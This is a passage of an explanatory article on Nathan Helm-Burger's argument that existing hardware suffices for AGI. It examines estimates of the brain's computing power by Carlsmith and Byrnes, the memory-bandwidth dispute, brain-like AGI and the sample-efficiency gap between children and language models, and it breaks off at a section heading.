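# Nathan Helm-Burger on brain-inspired AGI and the computing power of the brain

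## Who Nathan Helm-Burger is and what they argue

Nathan Helm-Burger is an AI safety researcher trained in neuroscience. They argue that existing computers are powerful enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They think AGI still requires better learning algorithms, and they expect some of those to come from the study of the brain. If Helm-Burger is right, AI could become much more capable without new data centres, and a government that tracked AI progress by counting chips would get little warning. Helm-Burger regards this as a danger and says they are trying to alert people to it.

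After graduate study in neuroscience, Helm-Burger spent five years in industry as a data scientist and machine learning engineer, according to a biography from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. A six-month grant from the Long Term Future Fund then paid for their move from general machine learning into AI safety, according to forum comments collected under *All of Nathan Helm-Burger's Comments + Replies*. Since then they have researched forecasts of AI capability, tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and ways of using neuroscience to make AI systems easier to interpret. Their profile on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, lists a job evaluating AI models at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but this looks out of date. In one comment they mention working at MATS, a programme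 that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The MATS staff page lists a research manager called Nathan, with no surname, who has the same mix of neuroscience, data science and machine learning, has also worked on biological risk, and is almost certainly Helm-Burger.

Three other people come up repeatedly in the debate. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote a long report on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who used biological quantities of that sort to forecast AI progress, a method called biological anchors. Steven Byrnes is a physicist turned AGI safety researcher who studies what he calls brain-like AGI, which would use the brain's main learning algorithms without copying its neurons.

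### Basic concepts

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, runs at about 10^14 (100 trillion) FLOP/s, so one V100 performs nearly 10^19 FLOP in a day. Estimates of the brain's computation often differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and people in this field seldom argue over a factor of two.

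Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses and make each receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of changes in those strengths. Artificial neural networks are loosely based on this idea. They use a large set of numbers, called weights, that are somewhat like synaptic strengths. The computer multiplies incoming signals by the weights and adds up the results.

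Because of this likeness, people are tempted to express a brain's computing power in FLOP/s. They usually count how many spikes arrive at synapses each second, decide how many arithmetic operations it would take to reproduce the useful effect of each arrival, and multiply the two numbers. The product is an estimate of brain compute, the FLOP/s a computer would need to match what a human brain does. Simulating every neuron in physical detail would take far more, because a simulation also has to reproduce chemistry that may contribute nothing to thinking.

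Brain compute concerns the computing power needed to run a mind, which is separate from the computation needed to produce one. Engineers train a neural network by feeding it examples and adjusting its weights a little after each batch, and the total FLOP this takes is the training compute. Training only has to be done once. Afterwards, anybody with the finished weights can run the model at a useful speed if their hardware has enough FLOP/s. A chip could therefore be fast enough to run a human-level AI even if nobody could afford to train one.

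A person's brain learns while it works. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, twenty years of life come to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person would need roughly that much training compute to reach an adult's abilities. Helm-Burger's position requires both hardware fast enough to run an AGI and a learning method efficient enough to train one.

### The argument in four steps

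Helm-Burger has not published the argument in one place. Its parts lie in the forum profile, in a long comment about what current AI models lack, and in *A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay they first wrote for a contest and then expanded for the forum LessWrong in 2024. A talk at the Foresight Institute adds a proposal for a new kind of network. Most of this is informal writing, some of it composed in reply to somebody else, and the comment and the essay have different purposes. The comment gives Helm-Burger's best guess about the next few years. The essay is a plan for surviving a bad scenario that they put at above 1% likelihood. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

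1. The part of the brain's computation that matters for AGI is within reach of existing hardware.
2. Today's learning algorithms use compute and data far less efficiently than is possible.
3. AI systems will soon automate the search for better algorithms, and will mine neuroscience for ideas.
4. Capability could therefore jump without more chips or more data.

The claims about brain compute and inefficient algorithms are empirical estimates about the present, and neuroscientists and machine learning researchers can already collect evidence for or against them. The claim about automated research is a forecast with a rough date. The jump in capability is also a forecast, but a conditional one that depends mostly on the inefficiency of current algorithms and the automation of research. It depends less on the estimate of brain compute. If matching a brain took a million times more hardware than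 anyone owns, better algorithms might reach a limit well short of AGI, and a low estimate of brain compute is a reason to think that no such limit exists.

#### The brain's computation is within reach

In the long comment, Helm-Burger says they have written a report explaining why Carlsmith's and Cotra's estimates of the brain's "AGI-relevant compute" are 10 to 100 times too high. No public copy of the report has turned up, so the calculation behind that figure could not be inspected. The comment also doesn't define "AGI-relevant". The phrase presumably excludes some of what a brain does for its body, such as regulating breathing, but the size of the correction could easily be tenfold or a hundredfold depending on how much is excluded.

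Another of Helm-Burger's comments seems to conflict with this. In it, they say they spent a few months on the brain FLOP/s question, compared their conclusions carefully with Carlsmith's, and arrived at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central figure. The two statements are compatible if the larger number covers the whole brain and the reduced one covers only the part an AGI would need, but this is a guess that can't be checked without the report.

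On operation count alone, existing hardware is enough even if Carlsmith is right and Helm-Burger's correction is wrong. Carlsmith's report, which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving hosts, gives a median of 10^15 FLOP/s for one specific type of brain model, and ten V100 chips supply that many operations per second. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, by Byrnes, gives a lower estimate, which a single gaming card roughly matches. The larger worry is that none of these numbers may deserve much trust. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith is pessimistic about how robust such estimates can be given the current state of neuroscience, and offers his own as best guesses from inconclusive evidence.

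#### Learning algorithms are far from their limits

Helm-Burger begins a long comment by agreeing with Byrnes that current models lack something. Helm-Burger calls it "mastery", the skill of modelling, predicting and deliberately manipulating some piece of reality. Their example is scientific work. A model may be able to write a good paper when given a dataset and a rough description of the experiment, but a scientist first has to get the data, which means running pilot studies and varying the parameters until a crude picture emerges of how the system behaves. Robotics has the same gap, and Helm-Burger gives three reasons for the slow progress there: novel situations are hard to simulate accurately, the link between an action and its consequence is harder to learn than a pattern in fixed data, and robots are difficult to build.

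Helm-Burger leaves open the possibility that current algorithms could acquire mastery. They write that the gap is not exactly an algorithmic limitation and attribute most of it to the amount of training required. Current methods need many lifetimes' worth of experience on a subject, which nobody can supply for most subjects. Better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Helm-Burger takes the same view of large language models. They think scaling up existing algorithms might eventually produce AGI, but incredibly inefficiently, and they agree with several critics that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is not quite the right architecture.

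*A Path to Human Autonomy* contrasts the room for improvement in deep learning algorithms with that in chips. Engineers understand physically what happens inside a graphics chip and know that it runs close to its capacity, so nobody expects rewriting its low-level code to make it a million times faster. Helm-Burger sees no comparable limit for deep learning. Researchers use scaling laws to predict a bigger model's performance, but these laws hold only for one particular algorithm, and a different algorithm would have a different curve. Helm-Burger also cites animals, whose speed of learning gives "some reason to believe" that machines are far from the optimum.

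That wording is suitably cautious. Animals show that faster learning is physically possible in a nervous system, but not that a program on ordinary chips could learn as fast. The essay doesn't quantify the difference between the two.

#### AI systems will take over the search

Helm-Burger wrote the comment when GPT-5 was still a future model. They guessed that a model at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6, or Claude 4 or 5, could automate the search for new algorithms well enough to find the necessary breakthroughs. They did not expect the search to take more than a year, and so expected a period of algorithmic discovery within two to three years.

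In the essay, Helm-Burger says that estimates of the speed-up from AI coding assistants ran from 5% to 20% at the time. They argue that if a new generation of models raised the speed-up past 100%, research would more than double in pace, and the extra research would produce better models that sped up research again. In the profile, they expect the automated process to mine neuroscience for insights and to become far more effective as a result. They tried a little of this by hand in the Foresight talk *Bottlenecks in the Brain*, which proposes a network architecture based on maps of the brain's wiring. But the profile gives no reason to think the largest gains lie in neuroscience, and an automated search might well find enough improvements in ordinary machine learning. The forecast of a jump in capability would still stand in that case, but the resulting AGI would have less to do with the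 brain.

#### Capability could jump on the same hardware

In the long comment, Helm-Burger concludes that AI is "primarily algorithm-constrained not hardware or data constrained". Once AI systems can do the research, progress would no longer depend on further growth in chips or training data. Helm-Burger does not expect the result to resemble a human mind. They imagine AI's skills improving together while staying as uneven as they are today, so that when mastery, which lags behind the others, reaches human level, many other skills are already well beyond it.

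*A Path to Human Autonomy* answers the most obvious objection, that a millionfold improvement in the next five years looks unlikely given past progress. Researchers have spent about seven years looking for something much better than the transformer and have found improvements worth perhaps a thousandfold in total. Helm-Burger replies that this extrapolation holds only if the amount of research stays about the same, and that automated research would change that.

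The reply is more plausible than it first appears. A thousandfold gain over seven years is three orders of magnitude, or about 2.7 times a year. A millionfold gain is six orders of magnitude, so achieving it in another seven years would require doubling the average pace, measured in orders of magnitude. Achieving it in five would require nearly tripling the pace. This assumes that improvements do not get harder to find, and the essay contains no evidence on that point. Helm-Burger calls the millionfold figure a "worst likely case", something with a reasonable chance of happening that society ought to be ready for, and does not present it as an expectation.

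Helm-Burger concludes from this that pausing the largest training runs would speed up the arrival of AGI, a view that many people worried about AI would resist. Researchers who could no longer build bigger language models would look for better algorithms instead, and the first large run after the pause could use what they found. Helm-Burger thinks banning the research itself would be even harder, because it does not need large blocks of compute, and a real ban would have to cover every unmonitored personal computer in the world.

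Helm-Burger's more recent remarks are in slight tension with that last point. In the comment that mentions MATS, they estimate that the safety experiments that most excite them would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented chips, and they expect to need many attempts. This does not directly contradict the earlier point, because the experiments are about safety. But if testing a new learning algorithm at a convincing scale costs a similar amount, whoever owns the most chips will be able to search for one fastest, and the jump in capability will depend on hardware after all.

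## Counting operations in the brain, and whether current chips can match them

Helm-Burger's claim that existing computers are fast enough for AGI depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody can measure directly. Most of the debate starts from a calculation by Carlsmith, and people mostly disagree about which numbers to put into it.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tries four ways of estimating brain compute and gives most weight to counting spikes, which he calls the mechanistic method. It multiplies three inputs:

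- the number of synapses, 10^14 to 10^15
- the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, 0.1 to 1
- the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one arriving spike, 1 to 100

The first two inputs give 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. Multiplying by the third, the number of floating-point operations per arriving spike, gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this range plausible, and his best guess of about 10^15 is its midpoint in orders of magnitude. The third input contributes as much of the spread as the other two together, and it is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the brain uses the spike for.

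Carlsmith uses his other methods mainly as checks. He compares existing artificial vision systems with the visual cortex and scales up to the whole brain, which gives weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. He also uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper limit, and thinks it less than 10% likely that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. All his figures are for computing power that would be enough with the right software, and a more efficient program might need less.

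### Byrnes's lower estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the same calculation and argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. His question differs slightly from Carlsmith's. He asks what it would take to run an AGI about three years after people learned how to build one, so he assumes programmers understand the algorithm and have had time to make it efficient.

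Byrnes lowers the estimated number of synapses to 10^14. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded up several times and did not account for the many neurons with fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1, though his working range of 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals at synapses per second allows for the higher rate. He counts each arrival as 1 FLOP, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, partly because one paper models the processing inside a cortical neuron as little more than logical ANDs and ORs.

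These changes bring the total down to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes thinks the real requirement is much lower, because a programmer who understands an algorithm does not have to simulate the hardware that originally ran it. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

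Byrnes divides the estimate by perhaps 100 for this and admits that he does not justify that number. He makes a further small reduction for brain functions an AGI could do without, such as smell, and a larger but uncertain one because evolution did not shape the brain for science.

Byrnes's bound can hold without the factor of 100, which looks like its weakest step. His other inputs give at most 10^14 FLOP/s before he applies it. If each arriving spike requires 100 FLOP, the total rises to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s, and the factor of 100 brings it back down. His bound is therefore in doubt only if he is wrong about both how much computation a spike requires and how much understanding the algorithm reduces the total.

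### Helm-Burger's two statements

Helm-Burger gave their figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s in November 2024, in an exchange with Byrnes under *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about how many copies of an AGI could run at first. Byrnes had written that 10^14 FLOP/s was a better guess for the brain than 10^15. Helm-Burger replied that, if they had to be more precise, they would raise their estimate slightly but keep it below 5 × 10^15. The figure covers what a brain does over a few seconds, which is mostly spiking, and Helm-Burger thinks accounting for slower molecular processes would change it little.

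They said their sources and reasoning differed from Carlsmith's, which would make the agreement between the two more impressive. The comment doesn't name the sources, so it is hard to know how much more. Helm-Burger also asked for the case for 10^14, and Byrnes declined to add anything publicly to his original post.

Helm-Burger made the other statement, that Carlsmith and Cotra overestimate the brain's "AGI-relevant compute" by 10 to 100 times, about seven months earlier. It is in a comment under Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI*, which appeared on 26 March 2024, and a copy of the post saved on 28 April already contains the comment. Dividing Carlsmith's best guess by 10 to 100 gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is near Byrnes's estimate.

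Helm-Burger may have changed their mind between spring and November. Their request for an argument in favour of 10^14 fits this, since someone who still held the earlier view should already have had arguments for it. But they don't mention a change of mind in the November comment.

The spring comment may instead have concerned only the part of the brain an AGI would need. That reading fits the wording, but the large reduction would still need explaining. Byrnes guesses that leaving out smell and similar functions reduces the computation by about a factor of two. He regards the cerebellum as mostly a workaround for slow neurons. It has half the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses, so leaving it out would probably give less than another factor of two. A reduction by a factor of 10, let alone 100, would require something else, perhaps a reduction like the one Byrnes makes for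 not simulating neurons.

### How much one neuron computes

Research published in 2026 bears on the most uncertain part of the estimate, the number of operations needed to process an arriving spike. In the simplest model of a neuron, known as integrate-and-fire, the cell adds up its inputs and sends a spike when the total passes a threshold, so each arriving spike takes about one addition. Real neurons receive their inputs through branching fibres called dendrites, which can process signals before they reach the cell body.

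Researchers can measure this processing by training an artificial network to imitate a neuron and seeing how large the network has to be. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that a single artificial unit can completely imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) reports that imitating a human pyramidal neuron, the main kind of large cell in the cortex, took a network with five to eight hidden layers. AlphaGalileo's 2026 press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* describes a new study that uses the same kind of test and credits human cortical neurons with a "remarkable computational advantage".

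*What can a neuron compute* (2026) instead tests what a single neuron could learn to do. Its method, TwinProp, starts from a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell. The researchers use a deep network, or "digital twin", that reproduces the simulated cell's behaviour to the millisecond. With the twin, they can work out how a small change to any synapse would alter the cell's output, which is difficult in the original simulation. They can then adjust the synapses' strengths and positions by the same method engineers use to train artificial networks.

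After this tuning, the single simulated cell classified images and sounds far better than an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved problems that normally require a network with several layers, such as deciding whether an odd number of its ten inputs were on. Performance fell sharply when the researchers disabled the dendrites' special electrical properties or merged the branches.

Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* covers a July 2026 study in which Attila Losonczy's team recorded from parts of individual neurons in living mice exploring virtual environments. When a mouse entered a completely new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did. The team concluded that dendrites compute on their own.

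All of this pushes estimates of brain compute upward, though how far is much less clear, and it counts most against Byrnes's figure of 1 FLOP per arriving spike. The size of a network that imitates a neuron is a poor guide to the minimum computation needed for the neuron's useful work, just as a faithful Super Nintendo imitation needs a far faster machine than the original. An ordinary computer can solve the ten-input problem in nine elementary steps. TwinProp also shows what a cell could do with carefully chosen synapses, but a rat's own learning may never arrange them so well. Carlsmith had already seen higher estimates from deep-network models of neurons in the retina, and treated them as very weak evidence.

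A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Byrnes estimates that the neocortex has about 20 billion neurons. If each has 300 dendritic branches, and each branch needs 10 FLOP a hundred times a second, the total is 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is sixty times Byrnes's bound and slightly above Helm-Burger's ceiling, but well inside Carlsmith's range. Apart from the neuron count, these inputs are guesses, and changing them could easily move the answer by a factor of ten either way.

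### How many chips this takes

Byrnes uses the RTX 4090, a gaming card that performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. For a data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100 is a convenient comparison. A commenter under Byrnes's post calculates that 17 of them would supply 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^15 each. Dividing each estimate of brain compute by these speeds gives the number of chips needed to keep pace with one brain:

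| Brain compute (FLOP/s) | Source of the figure | RTX 4090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess and the centre of Helm-Burger's estimate | 12 | 0.25 |
| 5 × 10^15 | Helm-Burger's ceiling | 60 | 1.25 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 1,200 | 25 |

The two columns of chips are not quite comparable. The H100's speed is a peak figure for very low-precision arithmetic, while the RTX 4090's is for more precise arithmetic, so the table overstates the H100's relative speed. However, newer data-centre chips are faster than the H100. The Fugaku supercomputer of 2020 ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is enough for even the top of Carlsmith's range.

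Carlsmith warns against reading his estimates this way. He assumes that a computer has all the memory it needs and can move data without delay, but real machines often spend much of their time waiting for data.

### The memory bandwidth dispute

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can fetch from its memory. For an RTX 4090 it is about 10^12, so the card can perform roughly 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. This ratio suits programs that use each fetched number many times, which a program modelled on the brain might not do.

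Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, criticised a draft of Byrnes's post on memory grounds. A long comment under the published version, almost certainly also Cannell's, gives the full objection. It accepts the figure of 10^14 synaptic events per second but argues that these events are sparse, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours and most synapses are silent at any moment. Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds on dense grids of numbers, where every entry takes part in the calculation. To run a brain's circuits in that form, a chip would have to represent the missing connections as zeros and process those too. The comment estimates that this would mean updating 10^15 synapses 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s.

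A program could skip the zeros, but memory bandwidth would then limit its speed. Cannell estimates that a single brain model would need to fetch about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. That is 100 times what an RTX 4090 can deliver, so running the model would take about 100 cards, however fast each one calculates.

Byrnes replies that an AGI would need to store far less than 10^14 bytes. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and general facts. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, probably compresses to about 100 gigabytes and in his view contains about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. These figures imply roughly 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for all of it. An RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, and people seem to use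 only a small part of their memory in any one thought.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the correction makes little difference to his conclusions, but at 100 gigabytes the card could read everything only ten times a second, and its 24 gigabytes of memory could not hold it all. The true amount may be much smaller, though.

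Cannell answers that the amount of information in a brain has little to do with the size of an efficient circuit. Compressing a model saves memory but increases the computation needed to use it, because the program has to read all of the compressed numbers to get anything out. On this view, the brain uses many synapses to reduce the computation it has to do.

Byrnes tests Cannell's theory against GPT-3. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a thought occupies a tenth of it for 0.3 seconds, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that a roughly comparable step of GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much, although under Cannell's theory the brain should need less. Cannell calculates 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain, and considers the two roughly equal.

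Even a tie in this comparison gives Cannell's theory little support. But nobody knows whether a "thought" accomplishes about as much as a step of GPT-3, and GPT-3 fell well short of human ability. One of Byrnes's main doubts is whether he is right about memory, since an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

### From data centres to personal computers

Data centres have enough memory even for that worst case. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 100 terabytes would fill about 1,250 of them, and the largest AI data centres contain more than 100,000 chips. Helm-Burger's claim that existing hardware is powerful enough to run an AGI therefore holds whichever figure in this dispute is right, provided somebody has the software and is willing to pay for a data centre.

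Helm-Burger also makes a much bolder forecast in a forum comment about banning artificial sentience, calling it "very likely" that within ten years anyone with a personal computer will be able to create a digital being of human-level capability. *A Path to Human Autonomy* is a little more cautious, giving a smaller chance that within five years a home computer will be enough to make a self-improving AI agent, and calling this very likely within 15.

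The disputed factors of ten matter a great deal here. At Helm-Burger's own estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, running in real time would take a dozen RTX 4090s, and if Cannell is right about bandwidth, it would take about a hundred. Running AGI at home would require computers that much faster, or an AGI that uses much less computation than a brain. Helm-Burger is counting on better algorithms, and the essay's home-computer scenario begins with AI systems discovering them.

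Byrnes, whose estimate is lower, thinks it 75% likely that a single gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He thinks it 85% likely that a high-end gaming PC bought in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. He kept both numbers after his corrections. He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and will make up for it with more hardware.

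Creating a digital being would also mean training it. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a single RTX 4090 would need more than 200 years to perform the computation in twenty years of human experience. Byrnes expects that the weights of a trained AGI would sooner or later leak onto the dark web, which might let a home user skip training.

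## Comparing brains with learning machines, and the designs this suggests

Helm-Burger thinks today's learning algorithms are very wasteful, and takes the brain as the main evidence that better ones exist. The brain is also one of the places Helm-Burger would look for them. Byrnes holds a stronger version of this view and has worked it out in much more detail.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes separates what a brain circuit does from how it does it. One of his examples is a cluster of about thirty neurons in lobsters and other crustaceans. Neuroscientists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still can't fully explain how it works. Yet it only produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer could write in one line of Python.

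Byrnes expects the same of the neocortex. Its mechanisms may be hopelessly messy, but if a circuit helps an animal learn or predict, there should be an understandable reason, and a programmer could write ordinary code that does the same job. An AGI could therefore use the brain's high-level algorithms and ignore its spiking neurons. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may have survived because it happened to help in hundreds of unrelated situations.

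The distinction between these regions is central to his picture of the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem. Its output is useless early in life and improves only with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem, which the genome specifies in detail. It controls some behaviour directly and supplies innate drives by sending reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's cortex may run similar algorithms to a person's, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's might reward high social status.

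The division explains why animals seem to process the same sights twice. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and no one can predict which of its neurons will represent such shapes. So the brainstem needs its own visual system, even if it is a crude one.

Byrnes also points to the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and other learning regions. It makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. He concludes that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning system. The trend is consistent with this, but it doesn't show which algorithm the system runs, which an AGI programmer would need to know.

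Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account "a remarkable synthesis". The writer was already sympathetic to such ideas, having proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals.

The main consequence for AI safety is that a brain-like AGI would not necessarily want what people want. Byrnes thinks it would need some innate curiosity, at least early in training, but could do without the instincts behind guilt and kindness. Some sociopaths seem to lack those instincts and still understand the world well.

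### "Mastery" and what language models lack

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that no further training or scaling would turn large language models into AGI. He thinks they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing knowledge but gives them no clear way past it. His test of AGI is whether a system could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. The system could start with little knowledge of the business, as long as it could work out what it needed.

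Helm-Burger uses "mastery" for much the same ability, and also describes it as "building your own new models rather than absorbing models built by others". Helm-Burger thinks existing algorithms might acquire mastery with enough experience, but Byrnes thinks more experience would not be enough because language models use the wrong kind of algorithm.

They also disagree about how much language models will help find the better algorithm. Helm-Burger expects them to do much of the searching, while Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. Byrnes adds that it would matter little to him if the models did find it, because his main concern is what comes afterwards.

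Byrnes makes more extreme predictions than Helm-Burger about what would follow the discovery. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch. He also thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Part of his reasoning is that once people understand the brain's method in outline, they will have 100,000 published papers to consult about the details. This resembles Helm-Burger's forecast that AI will mine neuroscience for insights.

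Byrnes and Helm-Burger use "brain-like" in different senses, as an exchange under *Four visions of transformative AI success* shows. Byrnes describes four hopeful futures there, one of which depends on enhancing biological brains or merging them with machines. Helm-Burger suggested dropping the biological neurons in favor of an AGI so brain-like that it is basically an accurate emulation of a whole brain, which people could trust as much as they trust a human, "which isn't necessarily all that much".

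Byrnes replied that the use of biological neurons is a useful way to distinguish merging people with machines from emulating brains, because the two projects need different research. Merging requires very advanced brain-computer interfaces, whereas emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring. An emulation could also run a hundred times faster than a person and make copies of itself.

Helm-Burger's reason for trusting an accurate brain emulation doesn't extend to brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense. The emulation would include a particular person's Steering Subsystem, with its social instincts, whereas Byrnes expects developers of brain-like AGI to build the learning part and choose the drives themselves. In the same comment, Helm-Burger hopes that obedient AI tools will help governments suppress dangerous AI long enough for somebody to develop emulation, enhanced humans or better-aligned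 tools.

### How complicated the brain really is

Byrnes's confidence depends on the brain being simpler than it looks, which Helm-Burger has questioned. In their November 2024 exchange about the brain's FLOP/s, Helm-Burger pointed out that neurons do more than exchange spikes. Over longer periods, chains of signalling proteins and changes in gene expression alter how a cell behaves. These processes are too slow to add much to the operation count, but Helm-Burger thinks they should affect how complex people consider the brain's computation and learning to be. Helm-Burger also thinks some people greatly underestimate this complexity and others overestimate it.

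Byrnes answered that people easily mistake their own ignorance for complexity. He linked to part of a chess-playing program and asked Helm-Burger to imagine reading a compressed version of the code without having heard of chess. The code would look inscrutable, though a programmer who knew the game could write it in a few days. Similarly, a baffling series of protein reactions might turn out to store a memory under certain conditions, or to add one to a counter.

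The analogy works best for circuits whose purpose is already known. The lobster's neurons observably produce a rhythm, and the rules of chess are published. But nobody knows what most of the molecular machinery involved in learning is for, and finding out could take longer than writing the code afterwards. Byrnes partly concedes this, since he says slow processes matter more to the difficulty of creating an AGI than to the difficulty of running one. He also describes a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996, which worked partly through electrical side effects that no engineer would have planned. Evolution has had far longer to produce such effects in neurons.

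### What animals' learning speed implies

Helm-Burger makes the point in *A Path to Human Autonomy* that a scaling law describes only one algorithm. Byrnes gives the example of a well-known 2020 paper that plotted the performance of transformers and LSTMs, an older design, against their size. The two curves differed. A third kind of algorithm could have a much better curve, and how quickly animals learn suggests that one exists.

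Language gives the clearest numbers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, estimates that a child has heard about 100 million words by age 12. It lists Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as trained on 36 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. At roughly two tokens per word, the child has heard 200 million tokens, and Qwen 3 was trained on 180,000 times as many. Frank (2023) finds that language models receive up to five orders of magnitude more language than children, and at least three orders more than even the most literate adults.

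The LessWrong post argues that most of this gap is an illusion, because people bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a task. It cites an experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game. People finished in under two minutes with ordinary graphics, but needed more than twenty when the disguises hid what the objects were. The players had been relying on things they already knew, such as that ladders are for climbing.

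#### Evolution's share of the learning

Some of what people know could come from evolution, which would make a comparison with one lifetime unfair. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that the largest models take up terabytes, so the genome is much too small to hold an equivalent set of trained weights. It could hold a learning rule, a rough wiring plan and a set of drives, which is what Byrnes's account requires.

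Evolution may therefore have done the hardest part, which was finding the algorithm. An engineer who found the same algorithm could use it without repeating hundreds of millions of years of selection, so that history doesn't explain the gap in data, though it suggests that finding the algorithm could take a long time.

#### Sight, sound and touch

Children also learn from their senses. The LessWrong post estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes of data, roughly 15 times the information in a large text corpus. Both Byrnes and the Dwarkesh Podcast essay reply that people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people, and thinks more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. Sensory experience must still help a child connect words with things, but the amount of it can't explain why people learn quickly.

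#### The size of the brain

The brain has 100 trillion synapses or more, and the largest language models probably have between 5 and 10 trillion weights. Bigger networks need less data, so the brain might simply be trading size for experience. The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022, makes it possible to calculate how far this goes. It predicts a language model's error *L* from its number of weights *N* and its training tokens *D*:

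*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*E*, *A* and *B* are constants. An infinitely large network would make the middle term zero, so the last term could be larger for the same error, and the network would need less data. If engineers divided the original network's compute optimally between size and data, its middle term is 0.82 times its last one. The infinite network then needs 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay reports this as a factor of about 10.

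Companies often train small models on more data than is optimal, and the possible saving is larger for these models. The formula gives a saving of about 55 times for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This is still thousands of times too small to explain the gap.

The law covers transformers trained in the usual way and may not apply to brains. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains are enormous networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied and carefully filtered data. If so, size would matter a great deal, but only with a different training method. That would support Helm-Burger's claim that better algorithms are available.

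#### Saving data or saving compute

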